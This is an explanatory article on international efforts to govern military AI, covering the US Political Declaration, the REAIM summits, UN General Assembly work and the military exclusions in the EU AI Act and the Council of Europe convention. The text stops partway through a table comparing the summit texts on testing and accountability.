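# The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, the REAIM summits and the UN talks on military AI

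## Why military AI is discussed apart from civilian AI

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits and the UN General Assembly's work on military AI are three diplomatic efforts to agree on how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The United States drafted the Political Declaration and presented it in February 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits the same month, and companies, academics and civil society take part in them alongside governments. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, took up the subject in 2024. So far none of these efforts has produced a binding rule.

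The Political Declaration, the REAIM summits and the UN talks are deliberately separate from lawmaking on civilian AI. The main civilian texts exclude military use in their opening articles, so very little of what a lawyer knows about AI regulation applies to an army.

### What counts as military AI

Much of what armies do with AI doesn't involve weapons. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, lists communications, intelligence, logistics, planning, surveillance and training alongside weapon systems. *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, an overview from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), adds counter-piracy and border security. The term "military AI capability" covers all of these uses.

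The most harmless military uses of AI are back-office systems, such as software that predicts when a fleet of trucks will need spare parts and orders them. A mistake leaves some trucks idle, and any haulage company could run the same software.

A decision-support system recommends or ranks options for a person who formally decides. For example, a program might search drone video and intercepted calls and produce a ranked list of possible targets, which an officer approves or rejects one by one. How much the officer really decides depends on the time and information available, and on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

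Once activated, an autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. For example, a crew may choose when and where to launch a drone, which then finds, selects and strikes radar transmitters in that area by itself. States still disagree on the exact definition. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe long disputes over whether it should include the word "lethal" in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI.

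The difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon is smaller in practice than the definitions suggest. If an officer approves every entry on a program's target list within seconds, the program is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has formally made the decision, but the difference may be slight for the people on the list. This is a large part of the case for discussing military uses of AI beyond weapons.

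### Treaty, resolution, declaration

States can put an agreement about AI into several kinds of text, which differ greatly in what they require.

States accept a treaty as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament and usually well after signing it. For example, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention was still not in force, because it needs five ratifications, at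 least three of them from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three.

A General Assembly resolution needs only a majority. Its appeals to states are recommendations, and even states that vote in favour have no legal duty to follow them. A resolution does have force inside the UN, where the Assembly can order a report, convene a meeting or set up a body. Its resolutions on military AI have mostly worked by starting processes of this kind. Drafts on this subject go first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security.

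A political declaration is not legally binding. One or more governments write a text and invite others to endorse it, which means to publicly state their political support. Summit outcome documents work the same way. States do not ratify these texts, no court enforces them, and a later government can drop the commitment without breaking any law. The Political Declaration therefore sets out "best practices that the endorsing States believe should be implemented", with "should" where a treaty would have "shall".

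Endorsing the Declaration still has some effect, because it puts a government on record and lets allies, journalists and its own parliament compare its conduct with its words. It also brings the state into the follow-up meetings. A State Department official described the Declaration in August 2023 as "a launch pad for sustained dialogue among endorsing states". But endorsement cannot add or remove a legal duty. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and requires armies to tell civilians from combatants, applies to endorsers and non-endorsers alike.

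The United States deliberately chose a non-binding text. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* explains that this form leaves militaries flexible and implies that existing international law already regulates AI well enough. Many other states wanted a treaty on autonomous weapons. An official of Stop Killer Robots, the coalition campaigning for one, called the Declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". A non-binding text is faster to agree on. The Declaration went from first draft to a list of endorsers in nine months, while the Framework Convention has moved far more slowly. But governments can move quickly when a text doesn't bind them, so a long list of endorsers is weak evidence that any army has changed what it does.

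### The military exclusions in civilian AI law

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the most detailed of the civilian laws. Article 2(3) excludes any AI system insofar as someone sells, deploys or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity". The final phrase extends the exemption to a private contractor running targeting software as well as the ministry that hired it. Article 2(3) also exempts systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the Union exclusively for those purposes, and it does not affect member states' powers over national security.

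So the test is the purpose of the use. The type of software does not matter, and neither does the uniform of the user. Recital 24, part of the explanatory preamble and not itself a binding rule, works through the mixed cases:

| Case | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| An army takes a system made for the civilian market and uses it for military purposes | No, even if the army changes nothing in it |
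| Someone puts a military system to civilian, humanitarian or police use, even temporarily | Yes, and whoever uses it this way must make sure that it complies |
| A company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes | Yes for the company, but the army's military use stays outside |

The recital gives two reasons for the military exclusion. The first is that national security remains the responsibility of each member state under the EU's founding treaty. The second is that defence falls under public international law, which the legislators considered "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force.

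The EU's second reason works only if international law settles what armies may leave to machines, and states disagree on whether it does. Bruun and colleagues report that in the talks on autonomous weapons, Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States regards human control and judgment as useful guidance, not as existing legal requirements.

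The scope of the exclusion is also unclear. A commentary on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional law, says that it is difficult in practice to distinguish national security, which is outside the Act, from public security, which is inside it. Legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. They rewrote two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added a new one, but did not change the exclusion in paragraph 3.

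The Council of Europe's convention excludes defence more bluntly, in Article 3(4): "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this ..." The drafters had little room to include it, because the organisation's Statute keeps national defence out of everything the Council does. In the explanatory report to the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) notes that the wording comes from the Statute and adds that international law still covers military AI.

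Article 3(2) gives national security a more limited exemption. A state need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that those activities respect international law, including human rights obligations, and the state's own democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report, this exemption is narrow. The convention still covers the ordinary uses of a dual-use system, which has both security and ordinary uses. It also covers regular police work as long as national security is not at stake.

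The UN also separates military AI from civilian AI. In August 2025, the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military uses.

### Limits on delegation

The gap these exclusions leave is easiest to see in limits on delegation, which are rules that keep a decision, or a defined part of it, with a human being. Under Article 5(3) of the AI Act, for example, when police use live facial recognition in public places, nobody may take a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output.

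If an army uses the same cameras and software at a checkpoint in a war zone, the use is exclusively military and the AI Act no longer prohibits acting on a match alone. A soldier who does so may still break humanitarian law, orders or a national policy.

An equivalent from the military forums would have to identify a decision, specify which part of it a person must take, and carry some consequence for a state that ignored it. The strictest version would be a reserved decision, which a person must take however capable the machine is. General appeals to responsibility or human involvement do not meet these requirements, however many governments endorse them, because an army can satisfy them without changing who or what decides.

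### From autonomous weapons to military AI

Before 2023, diplomatic talks on military AI covered only a narrow part of the field, lethal autonomous weapons. They took place mainly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where states have discussed these weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus. The mandate covered lethal autonomous weapons, and the CCW itself deals with weapons, so a program that only recommends targets had no obvious place on the agenda. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls autonomous weapons "an important yet narrow field of application".

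Some of the reasons for widening the subject beyond autonomous weapons were about risk. An army can misidentify civilians because of a bad recommendation from software as well as because of an autonomous weapon. When the UN secretary-general collected views on military AI in 2025, contributors' worries included less time for targeting decisions and unintended escalation between states. Many thought such risks were greatest where AI supports decisions to use force, and a good deal of the software that does this is not an autonomous weapon.

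Other reasons concerned the benefits of military AI. Mallory Stewart, then the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, argued in 2023 that AI analysis could improve logistics and give commanders a better picture of the battlefield, helping them avoid unintended engagements and reduce civilian casualties. A debate about responsible use leaves much more room for that argument than a debate about whether to ban a class of weapons.

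A new forum with a broader subject and a non-binding format also suited the United States tactically. In the CCW talks, a clear majority of states wanted a binding instrument, the United States opposed one, and the consensus rule kept results modest. The Stop Killer Robots official accused the United States of trying "to radically undermine" the effort towards a treaty. The suspicion is understandable, but it is not a reason to reject the wider subject. Software that recommends targets was missing from the agenda, regardless of who gained from adding it, and states that favour a treaty on autonomous weapons, including Austria and Brazil, have since co-sponsored the General Assembly's work on military AI.

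UNIDIR credits the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration with preparing the ground for the UN General Assembly's work on military AI. The Assembly's first resolution on the subject asked the secretary-general to focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. This left those weapons to the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and started a separate UN process for other military uses of AI.

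### Timeline

- February 2023: The first REAIM summit meets in The Hague, and the United States presents the Political Declaration there.
- November 2023: The United States opens a revised Declaration with a first group of endorsing states.
- August and September 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force and the Council of Europe's convention opens for signature, both without military use.
- September 2024: The second REAIM summit meets in Seoul.
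- December 2024: The General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239, its first on AI in the military domain.
- June 2025: The UN secretary-general publishes a report on military AI beyond autonomous weapons.
- December 2025: The General Assembly adopts resolution 80/58 and schedules informal exchanges on military AI.
- February 2026: The third REAIM summit, postponed from September 2025, meets in A Coruña, Spain.
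- June 2026: Date set for the three days of informal exchanges in Geneva.
- November 2026: Date set for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, in the year when the mandate of its expert group on autonomous weapons ends.

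## What the Political Declaration asks of states

The Political Declaration, which states have endorsed since November 2023, is two pages long. It has a preamble, ten measures lettered A to J, six commitments and a paragraph of definitions. The word "must" appears only in the preamble, where it refers to compliance with international law, which was already compulsory. The ten measures are things that states "should" do, but endorsing states also make six commitments about what they "will" do. The first is to implement the ten measures, so an endorsement is a political promise to carry them out.

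Steene and Jenks's commentary, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), goes through the Declaration paragraph by paragraph and is the fullest guide to its wording. Of the two, only Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration; Chris Jenks is a legal adviser to the US Army. They wrote partly to promote the Declaration, so their commentary is good evidence of what the American drafters intended but weaker evidence of how other governments read the text.

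The Declaration's scope is very wide. Steene and Jenks write that "military AI capabilities" is "not a euphemism for AI-enabled weapons". The term covers weapons, decision support, intelligence analysis, accounting, payroll, recruitment and promotion. The Declaration defines AI just as broadly, as the ability of machines to perform tasks that would otherwise require human intelligence, and does not mention machine learning. Air defence systems such as Patriot have had a fully automatic mode for decades, but they run on fixed if-then rules, as Breaking Defense's *Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2023) points out. A government could reasonably count them as military AI or leave them out.

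### Legal compliance

Under measure B, a state should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep its use of military AI consistent with its obligations under international law. In a legal review, lawyers assess before a system enters service whether its expected use would be lawful. Reviews are only one example of such steps, and Steene and Jenks also count training in the law of armed conflict and channels for reporting violations. A state that never reviews its software could therefore still argue that it complies.

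Under the second sentence of Measure B, states should "consider" how AI could help them apply humanitarian law and protect civilians better. Steene and Jenks read this as going beyond what the law requires. It is also very easy to satisfy, since a staff study that led to no change would count.

### Senior oversight

Under Measure A, states should ensure that their military organisations "adopt and implement these principles". In practice, this means a ministry has to turn the Declaration into its own policies and orders.

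Under measure C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately oversee" the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications", which the Declaration does not define. Steene and Jenks point out that measure C covers development and deployment but not use. For use, they refer readers to the measures on law, care and training. If a deputy minister approves a program that recommends targets, and a year later the units running it begin to accept its recommendations within seconds, measure C gives the deputy minister no reason to look at the program again.

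Steene and Jenks offer Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, as a model for measure C. Senior officials review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive has exceptions, including one for certain operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks. According to Breaking Defense, the deputy secretary of defense can also waive its restrictions "in cases of urgent military need". An endorsing state that copied American practice exactly would have a serious review process that it could bypass in wartime.

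### Personnel

Under measure E, "relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI. Steene and Jenks say that this includes obeying the law of armed conflict. They also cite a 2022 Pentagon strategy that describes care as considering risks from the start of a project while still developing AI at the pace the department needs. Measure E contains nothing an inspector could check, so a state would have to write its own engineering rules and operating procedures to give it any content.

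Under Measure G, states should train the people who use an AI system, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to reduce the risk of automation bias. For example, an officer working from a ranked list of targets would need to know what data the program relies on and when it tends to go wrong.

In their commentary, Steene and Jenks write that users and commanders "must make context-informed judgments", but to meet Measure G, a state need only train people to be able to make them. A state could train an officer properly and then give them so many recommendations per shift that judgment becomes impossible. Steene and Jenks also write that understanding a system will reduce automation bias, but they offer no evidence for this.

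### Engineering

Four measures concern how a state builds or buys AI. One of them, measure D, is to take "proactive steps to minimize unintended bias". Steene and Jenks give a sensible reason for the word "unintended", which looks evasive, by pointing out that a state may want some biases. An army short of air defence officers, for example, might want its promotion software to favour them. The standard is "minimize" rather than "eliminate", they explain, because nobody can remove all unintended bias. They list race, religion and sex among the biases that a state should look for. However, measure D would not cover a bias against an ethnic group that a government built in deliberately, and any prohibition would have to come from other law.

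Under measure F, a state's "relevant defense personnel" should be able to see and audit the methods, data sources, design process and documentation used to develop its military AI. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that this means the state's own defence establishment. The measure does not give courts, allied governments or outside researchers access. It could still be hard for a ministry to meet, especially one that buys its AI from a company, because the contract would have to give the ministry access to the supplier's records. SIPRI (2026) describes procurement as a way for states to implement responsible military AI, but only if they deliberately structure it for that purpose.

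Under Measure H, military AI should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and be engineered to fit them. Paul Dean, a senior State Department arms control official, explained in the department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024) that the United States did not want countries to buy an AI application and then use it for something its designers never intended. He gave the example of software that helps a country monitor its surrounding waters. Mallory Stewart, also of the State Department, made a similar point in Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024), using the example of lawyers whom courts had fined for filing briefs that cited cases ChatGPT had invented.

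General-purpose language models fit measure H badly, because the same model can translate, write code and summarise intelligence. Armed forces want these models, and NATO, in its revised AI strategy, considers it vital to use generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable. A careful ministry could define a separate use for each installation and build the software around it, but a less careful one could define the use simply as "staff support". That seems too loose to meet the measure's requirement of a "well-defined" use, but the Declaration sets no standard for how narrow a use must be.

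Measure I says that states should test the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI "within their well-defined uses and across their entire life-cycles". To follow it, a state would have to test a system before fielding it and keep testing it afterwards. If the system continues to learn in service, the state should also check that critical safety features have not degraded. Steene and Jenks say that testing should be more rigorous where failure would do more harm. Measure I covers only the uses defined under measure H, so a vague or unrealistic definition also weakens the testing.

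### Safeguards

Under measure J, states should put "appropriate safeguards" in place against failures, such as the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to respond to unintended behaviour, for instance by disengaging or deactivating a system. Steene and Jenks apply this to all military AI and scale the safeguards to the harm a failure could do.

Breaking Defense described the safeguards as including, if necessary, a kill switch for humans to use, but a state can satisfy measure J with a safeguard that involves no human. Steene and Jenks give the reasonable example of an AI system that monitors a space rocket and destroys it if something goes wrong, which is safer than manual monitoring because the machine reacts much faster.

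### The six commitments

Besides implementing the measures, endorsing states will:

- make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation
- support other appropriate efforts towards responsible and lawful use
- continue discussions among themselves
- promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones
- promote the measures to the rest of the world, without prejudice to talks in other forums

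The promise to release information would be the easiest for an outsider to check, but the Declaration sets no deadline or reporting format and names no reviewer, and each state decides what information is appropriate. A government could publish one paragraph and say it had kept its promise. The commitment to refine and add measures may matter more in the long run, because it lets endorsing states agree on stricter measures without starting a new text.

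### Pentagon and NATO origins

Little of the Declaration's wording was new in 2023. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its own use of AI, which an advisory board had spent 15 months developing. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists them: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The "reliable" principle included "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing across "entire life cycles", which became measures H and I. The "governable" principle included the ability to detect unintended consequences and to "disengage or deactivate" a system, which became measure J. Measures D, E, F and G also closely resemble principles among the five.

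NATO adopted six principles in 2021 that largely follow the Pentagon's, with a separate one for lawfulness. The lawfulness principle names both human rights law and humanitarian law, whereas the Declaration names only humanitarian law and otherwise refers to international law in general. Much of the Declaration therefore restated existing policy for the United States and its NATO allies, but it asked more of endorsers that had no military AI principles.

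### What changed between February and November 2023

The Declaration had twelve points when the United States first published it. *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduced them. The table compares them with the final text.

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal compliance (B) | "Effective steps" so that AI "will only be used consistent with" the law | "Appropriate steps"; "only" gone; new sentence on protecting civilians |
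| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use | Gone |
| Senior oversight (C) | Officials oversee "all" high-consequence AI | "All" gone; "effectively and appropriately" added |
| Principles (A) | "Adopt, publish, and implement" principles | Military organisations adopt and implement "these principles"; "publish" gone |
| Care (E) | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
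| Bias (D) | "Deliberate steps" | "Proactive steps" |
| Audits (F) | Auditable, with no mention of by whom | "Transparent to and auditable by" the state's relevant defence personnel |
| Training (G) | Understand the system and make context-informed judgments | Same, plus automation bias; judgments now "appropriate" |
| Defined uses (H) | Explicit, well-defined uses | Unchanged |
| Testing (I) | Monitor systems that keep learning | Monitoring is one example of how to check them |
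| Safeguards (J) | Build in the ability to detect problems and to disengage or deactivate | These abilities are examples of "appropriate safeguards" |
| Further discussions | Continue them, and include exports of military AI | Now among the six commitments; exports gone |

The final preamble also calls the points "measures" instead of "best practices", the term in the February version (U.S. State Department, 2023). It requires all military use of AI to comply with applicable international law, whereas the February sentence on legal compliance covered only use in armed conflict. This is a real improvement, given how much military use of AI happens outside armed conflict. The definition of AI also changed slightly. Its examples ended with "taking action" in February, as *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* quotes them, and end with "generating recommendations"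 in the final text, so decision support now clearly falls within the definition.

The main published account of these changes is *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) by Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Depp attributes the vast majority of the changes to haggling over individual words. Apart from the loss of the nuclear point, he considers the changes he discusses either improvements or "exceedingly minor".

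Parts of this account match the two texts. The final version adds automation bias and requires transparency as well as auditability. But the same sentence on audits now names the state's own defence personnel as the audience, a change Depp treats only as a stronger commitment. He also reads "proactive steps" as a sign that states should fix bias before it appears. He may be right, but NATO had used the phrase since 2021 and the Pentagon had used "deliberate steps" since 2020, so the negotiators may simply have preferred NATO's wording. The final version also now treats deactivation as an example, which is closer to NATO's wording than to the Pentagon's.

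The final text's list of commitments includes continuing to discuss the practices and promoting them, so Depp is wrong to write that it "completely abandoned" this commitment. The final text did drop the instruction to discuss exports, as well as the words "human judgment", "only" and "publish", but Depp mentions none of these changes.

The nuclear commitment is the only major removal with a documented reason. According to Depp, many signatories were reluctant to agree to limits on nuclear weapons because they thought doing so would legitimise the weapons. Depp is an outside analyst, but the explanation is plausible, since most endorsing states have no nuclear weapons. The United States continued to pursue the commitment elsewhere.

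Neither Depp nor Steene and Jenks explain the other removals, so any account of them is partly guesswork. The removal of "publish" is the easiest to understand, because in February each state was to publish principles for its armed forces, while in November all states were to adopt "these principles", which were already public. The commitment to release information partly makes up for the removal, but a state no longer has to publish its own rules.

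Replacing "effective" with "appropriate" changes the legal point more than dropping "only" does. A critic can cite an unlawful strike as evidence that a government's steps were not effective, but the government can still defend them as appropriate. The larger loss is that endorsing states no longer have any specific commitment to discuss exports. Dean's worry about countries misusing the AI they buy is partly about what sellers supply and what they tell their customers.

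The words "appropriate levels of human judgment" came from American weapons policy. *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails (2023)*, a Wired report, quotes the Pentagon's rule that commanders and operators should be able to exercise such judgment "over the use of force". Other governments may not have wanted to adopt an American formula whose meaning was in dispute, but there is no record of who objected. Measure G still mentions judgment as something that training should make possible, but the declaration no longer includes it in the care that people should exercise when they use a system.

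### "Appropriate" and "relevant"

Six of the ten measures (B, C, E, G, I and J) contain "appropriate" or "appropriately", though neither word was in B, C or G in the February version. In measures E and F, "relevant" limits which personnel are covered. Only A, D and H contain none of these words, and D uses "unintended" and "minimize" instead.

Steene and Jenks defend most of these words one at a time. They argue that "relevant" is necessary because different people develop, deploy and use a system, and not all of them need to take the same care. "Appropriate" lets the effort vary with the danger, so that a state tests a missile's guidance more rigorously than a payroll program. Dean made a broader version of this argument when he called the measures "meta rules", not tied to any particular technology or application. Some flexible wording is unavoidable with a scope this wide, because a single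 standard of testing would be too strict for payroll or too lax for missiles.

That defence justifies a sliding scale, but the Declaration doesn't contain one. The idea that safeguards should grow with the possible harm appears in the commentary but not in the measures, so a government could ignore it without contradicting the text. The drafters had a category for dangerous systems, "high-consequence applications", but used it only for senior oversight. They could have defined it and attached minimum requirements for testing or human review.

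The wording also has a less definite meaning outside the Pentagon, where it originated. In the 2020 principles, "appropriate levels of judgment and care" applied to the staff of one department, which had its own lawyers, test ranges and directives to determine what was appropriate. An endorsing state without those has only the word "appropriate" to guide it. SIPRI (2025) similarly describes the principles of current top-down frameworks for military AI in general as broad and often ambiguous. It presents a project to develop practical guidance with the people who work on these systems.

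Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, was more favourable in the Wired report. She called the measures "common sense agreements that everyone would agree to" and thought they could lead towards binding norms. Testing, documentation and training prevent a lot of accidents, and armies neglect them. But if everyone would agree to a measure anyway, endorsing it is little evidence of restraint. Depp, who also supports the Declaration, concedes that talking only to states that already agree "does little to change behavior".

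The text's limits are clearest for a program that recommends targets. A state could, in good faith, have lawyers review the program, a minister approve it, engineers test and document it, and instructors train its operators. If the operators then approved each target in a few seconds, the ministry could still argue that this was "appropriate care" in the circumstances, and a critic could dispute it. No measure sets a minimum review time, requires a second source of information or reserves the decision to strike for a person. Across both versions, only the point on nuclear weapons named a particular decision and required human control over it.

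## What the three REAIM summits agreed

The REAIM summits cover the same subject as the Political Declaration, but neither the United States nor China runs them. Each of the three summits produced an outcome document for governments to endorse.

### How the summits work

The Netherlands and South Korea founded REAIM to widen a debate that had mostly been about autonomous weapons, according to *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The Netherlands hosted the first summit in The Hague, South Korea the second in Seoul and Spain the third in A Coruña. Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom co-hosted the Seoul summit with the two founders.

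The host government drafts the outcome document and decides how much to consult others. South Korea held online consultations on its draft before the Seoul summit, but a few states later reported that they had first seen the text at the summit (Afina, 2026, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, UNIDIR). Late drafts are a problem because many governments need several ministries to approve an endorsement. States also complained that they did not know how hosts chose whom to invite, and that REAIM had no single office to contact between summits.

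Companies and academics take part in the discussions, but their status has varied across the three summit documents. The 2023 document invited "all stakeholders worldwide" to join it. The 2024 document invited states to join and everyone else to "support and associate with" it. The 2026 document described REAIM as "State-led".

The A Coruña summit drew 1,200 participants and more than 80 national delegations, Ermert (2026) reported for the German technology site heise. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI, which they are developing with Microsoft, Hitachi America and a Japanese defence technology foundation (UNIDIR, 2026). It makes sense to involve suppliers because they make many of the choices that determine how a system behaves. But UNIDIR says that collaborating on the guidelines implies neither endorsement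 nor a binding commitment.

### The regional meetings

Before each of the last two summits, the organisers held five regional consultations. The 2024 round took place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi, Santiago and online, and the 2025 round in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. RSIS considered them valuable mainly because they let smaller and poorer countries work out and state their positions.

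Afina attended all five meetings in 2025. UNIDIR ran the meetings, and South Korea and Spain paid for the report, so its praise for REAIM is not independent evidence. The report also describes the complaints at length.

At each meeting in 2025, participants worked through a fictional scenario in which they had to buy three kinds of military AI. They then divided votes among ten forms of assurance that a buyer might want. The table gives some of the results for decision-support systems, as a percentage of each region's votes.

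| Assurance | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and Caribbean | West Asia and Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Independent third-party review | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Complete control of maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Disclosure of vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |

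The participants' votes do not represent government positions, but the differences are large. Participants in Africa and the Middle East cared much more about controlling maintenance than those in Europe and North America, as one would expect from countries that buy most of their AI abroad and worry about depending on a foreign supplier. All five regions gave legal reviews a similar share, which suggests that these would be easier to agree on in a common text.

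### The Call to Action (2023)

The first outcome document, REAIM's Call to Action, has 25 points. In the first 16, which come before the heading "Our call to action", the endorsers mostly acknowledge, recognise and note things. For example, they recognise that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to.

Point 8 is typical. It warns that adopting AI too slowly may put a military at a disadvantage, and that adopting it too early, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. Both warnings are true, but a defence minister could quote the point to support either speeding up or slowing down adoption. A few of the early points go further, such as point 10, which says that militaries should have adequate data protection and quality controls from the early design phase.

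The nine remaining points are mainly invitations to talk, study and share good practice. Point 19 is the most useful. It invites states to develop national frameworks, strategies and principles on responsible military AI, but doesn't specify what these should contain. Point 23 encourages companies to share their policies on responsible use, "bearing in mind" national security and trade secrets.

The document calls for very little, which is probably part of why both the United States and China endorsed it. It was still a reasonable first step, because the aim in 2023 was to get military AI onto governments' agendas, and Afina credits the summit with doing so.

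### The Blueprint for Action (2024)

The second document, the Blueprint for Action from REAIM (2024), has 20 points on the effects of AI on peace and security, on implementation and on future governance. Unlike the Call to Action, it has a clause on human control over nuclear weapons.

Point 4 lists "high impact applications" that deserve particular attention from policymakers:

- AI-enabled weapons
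- decision-support systems for combat operations
- AI in cyber operations
- AI in electronic warfare
- AI in information operations

This list is more specific than the Political Declaration's undefined "high-consequence applications", and it clearly covers software that recommends targets. But the Blueprint states only that such applications "could include" these five, and no later point sets a higher standard for them. Governments that endorsed it therefore accepted the same principles for all military AI, whether the software ranks targets or orders spare parts.

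Point 9 lists principles that endorsers "acknowledge", and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. AI should be ethical, human-centred and lawful, with safeguards against malfunction and appropriate human involvement. Humans remain accountable for its effects, and personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces.

The Blueprint uses the word "commit" three times. Endorsers commit to discussing measures for responsible AI further, cooperating more on capacity-building and continuing dialogue. None of these commits a state to changing how its own forces use AI. The Blueprint also reassures militaries, in point 12, that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation.

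RSIS called the Blueprint a step forward but criticised it for giving no guidance on implementation and having no institution or funding to support it. RSIS proposed working groups on specific issues, each led by one of the co-hosts.

### Pathways to Action (2026)

Spain wanted the third summit to turn the agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs put it in *Summit 2026*. The resulting document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action*, is much more practical than its predecessors. It has 28 numbered paragraphs, of which the first seven are introductory and the other 21 contain the recommendations. Some press reports, including Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit*, incorrectly described it as 20 principles. Fewer states endorsed the document than either earlier text, and neither the United States nor China did.

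Among the national steps are to:

- train operators and their commanders, including a familiarisation phase before operational use
- write testing requirements into policy, doctrine and procurement
- conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, means and methods of warfare
- maintain audit trails and documentation, with mechanisms for reporting incidents
- appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer"

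Audit trails may be the most valuable of these. If an army strikes the wrong building on a program's recommendation, investigators need records of what data the program used, what it displayed and who approved the strike. Without them, it is hard to tell a software fault from an officer's carelessness. However, the paragraph does not specify what the records should contain or who should receive incident reports, so a ministry could avoid sharing either outside its own ranks.

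RSIS noted in 2025 that few countries have the capacity to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, and that AI is much harder to assess in such a review than a missile.

The international steps are voluntary confidence-building measures, meant to stop one state from misreading another's use of AI. States could share their policies and methods for legal reviews, run joint exercises and visit each other's facilities. They could also consider "crisis-communication arrangements" to reduce the risk of unintended escalation. For example, if an autonomous patrol boat strayed into a neighbour's waters, the two navies would have an agreed way to quickly establish that it had malfunctioned.

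#### Invite, encourage, consider

Paragraph 7 only "invite[s] all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow the 21 recommendations, including by complying with international law, which is already compulsory.

The endorsers invite states to act, but the verbs vary in strength from paragraph to paragraph. Some are direct, such as "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails. Others weaken the invitation further. States are invited to "consider" risk assessments before deploying a system and to "encourage" the appointment of a focal point, though each government could make that appointment itself. The wording on crisis communication is weaker still, since it is only one of several examples of voluntary measures for states to consider.

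States that endorse the Political Declaration say they "will" implement its measures. Pathways to Action contains no equivalent promise and does not use the word "commit", which appears three times in the Blueprint.

#### Artificial general intelligence

Paragraph 11 of the 2026 REAIM text asks states to anticipate that AI, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence, may improve faster than the methods for checking it. The text doesn't define either term, but AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and superintelligence means AI that is far better at it. Neither earlier outcome document mentioned them. The 2026 text's introduction also lists "loss of control" among the risks of military AI.

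The concern is specific and sensible. A military tests a system by checking what it does in situations that the testers can think of and judge, which gets harder as the system becomes more capable than the testers. But the paragraph makes no recommendation in response, such as holding back a system that a military can no longer test adequately.

### Testing and accountability in the three texts

The three documents show how far the summits moved on two duties that appear in all of them.

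| | Testing | Accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Call to Action (2023) | Adopting AI without enough testing may cause harm; states need to exchange more lessons on reducing risk | Endorsers "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions |
| Blueprint for Action (2024) | Endorsers commit to discussing measures such as "rigorous" testing protocols | Humans remain accountable, and accountability "can never be transferred to machines" |
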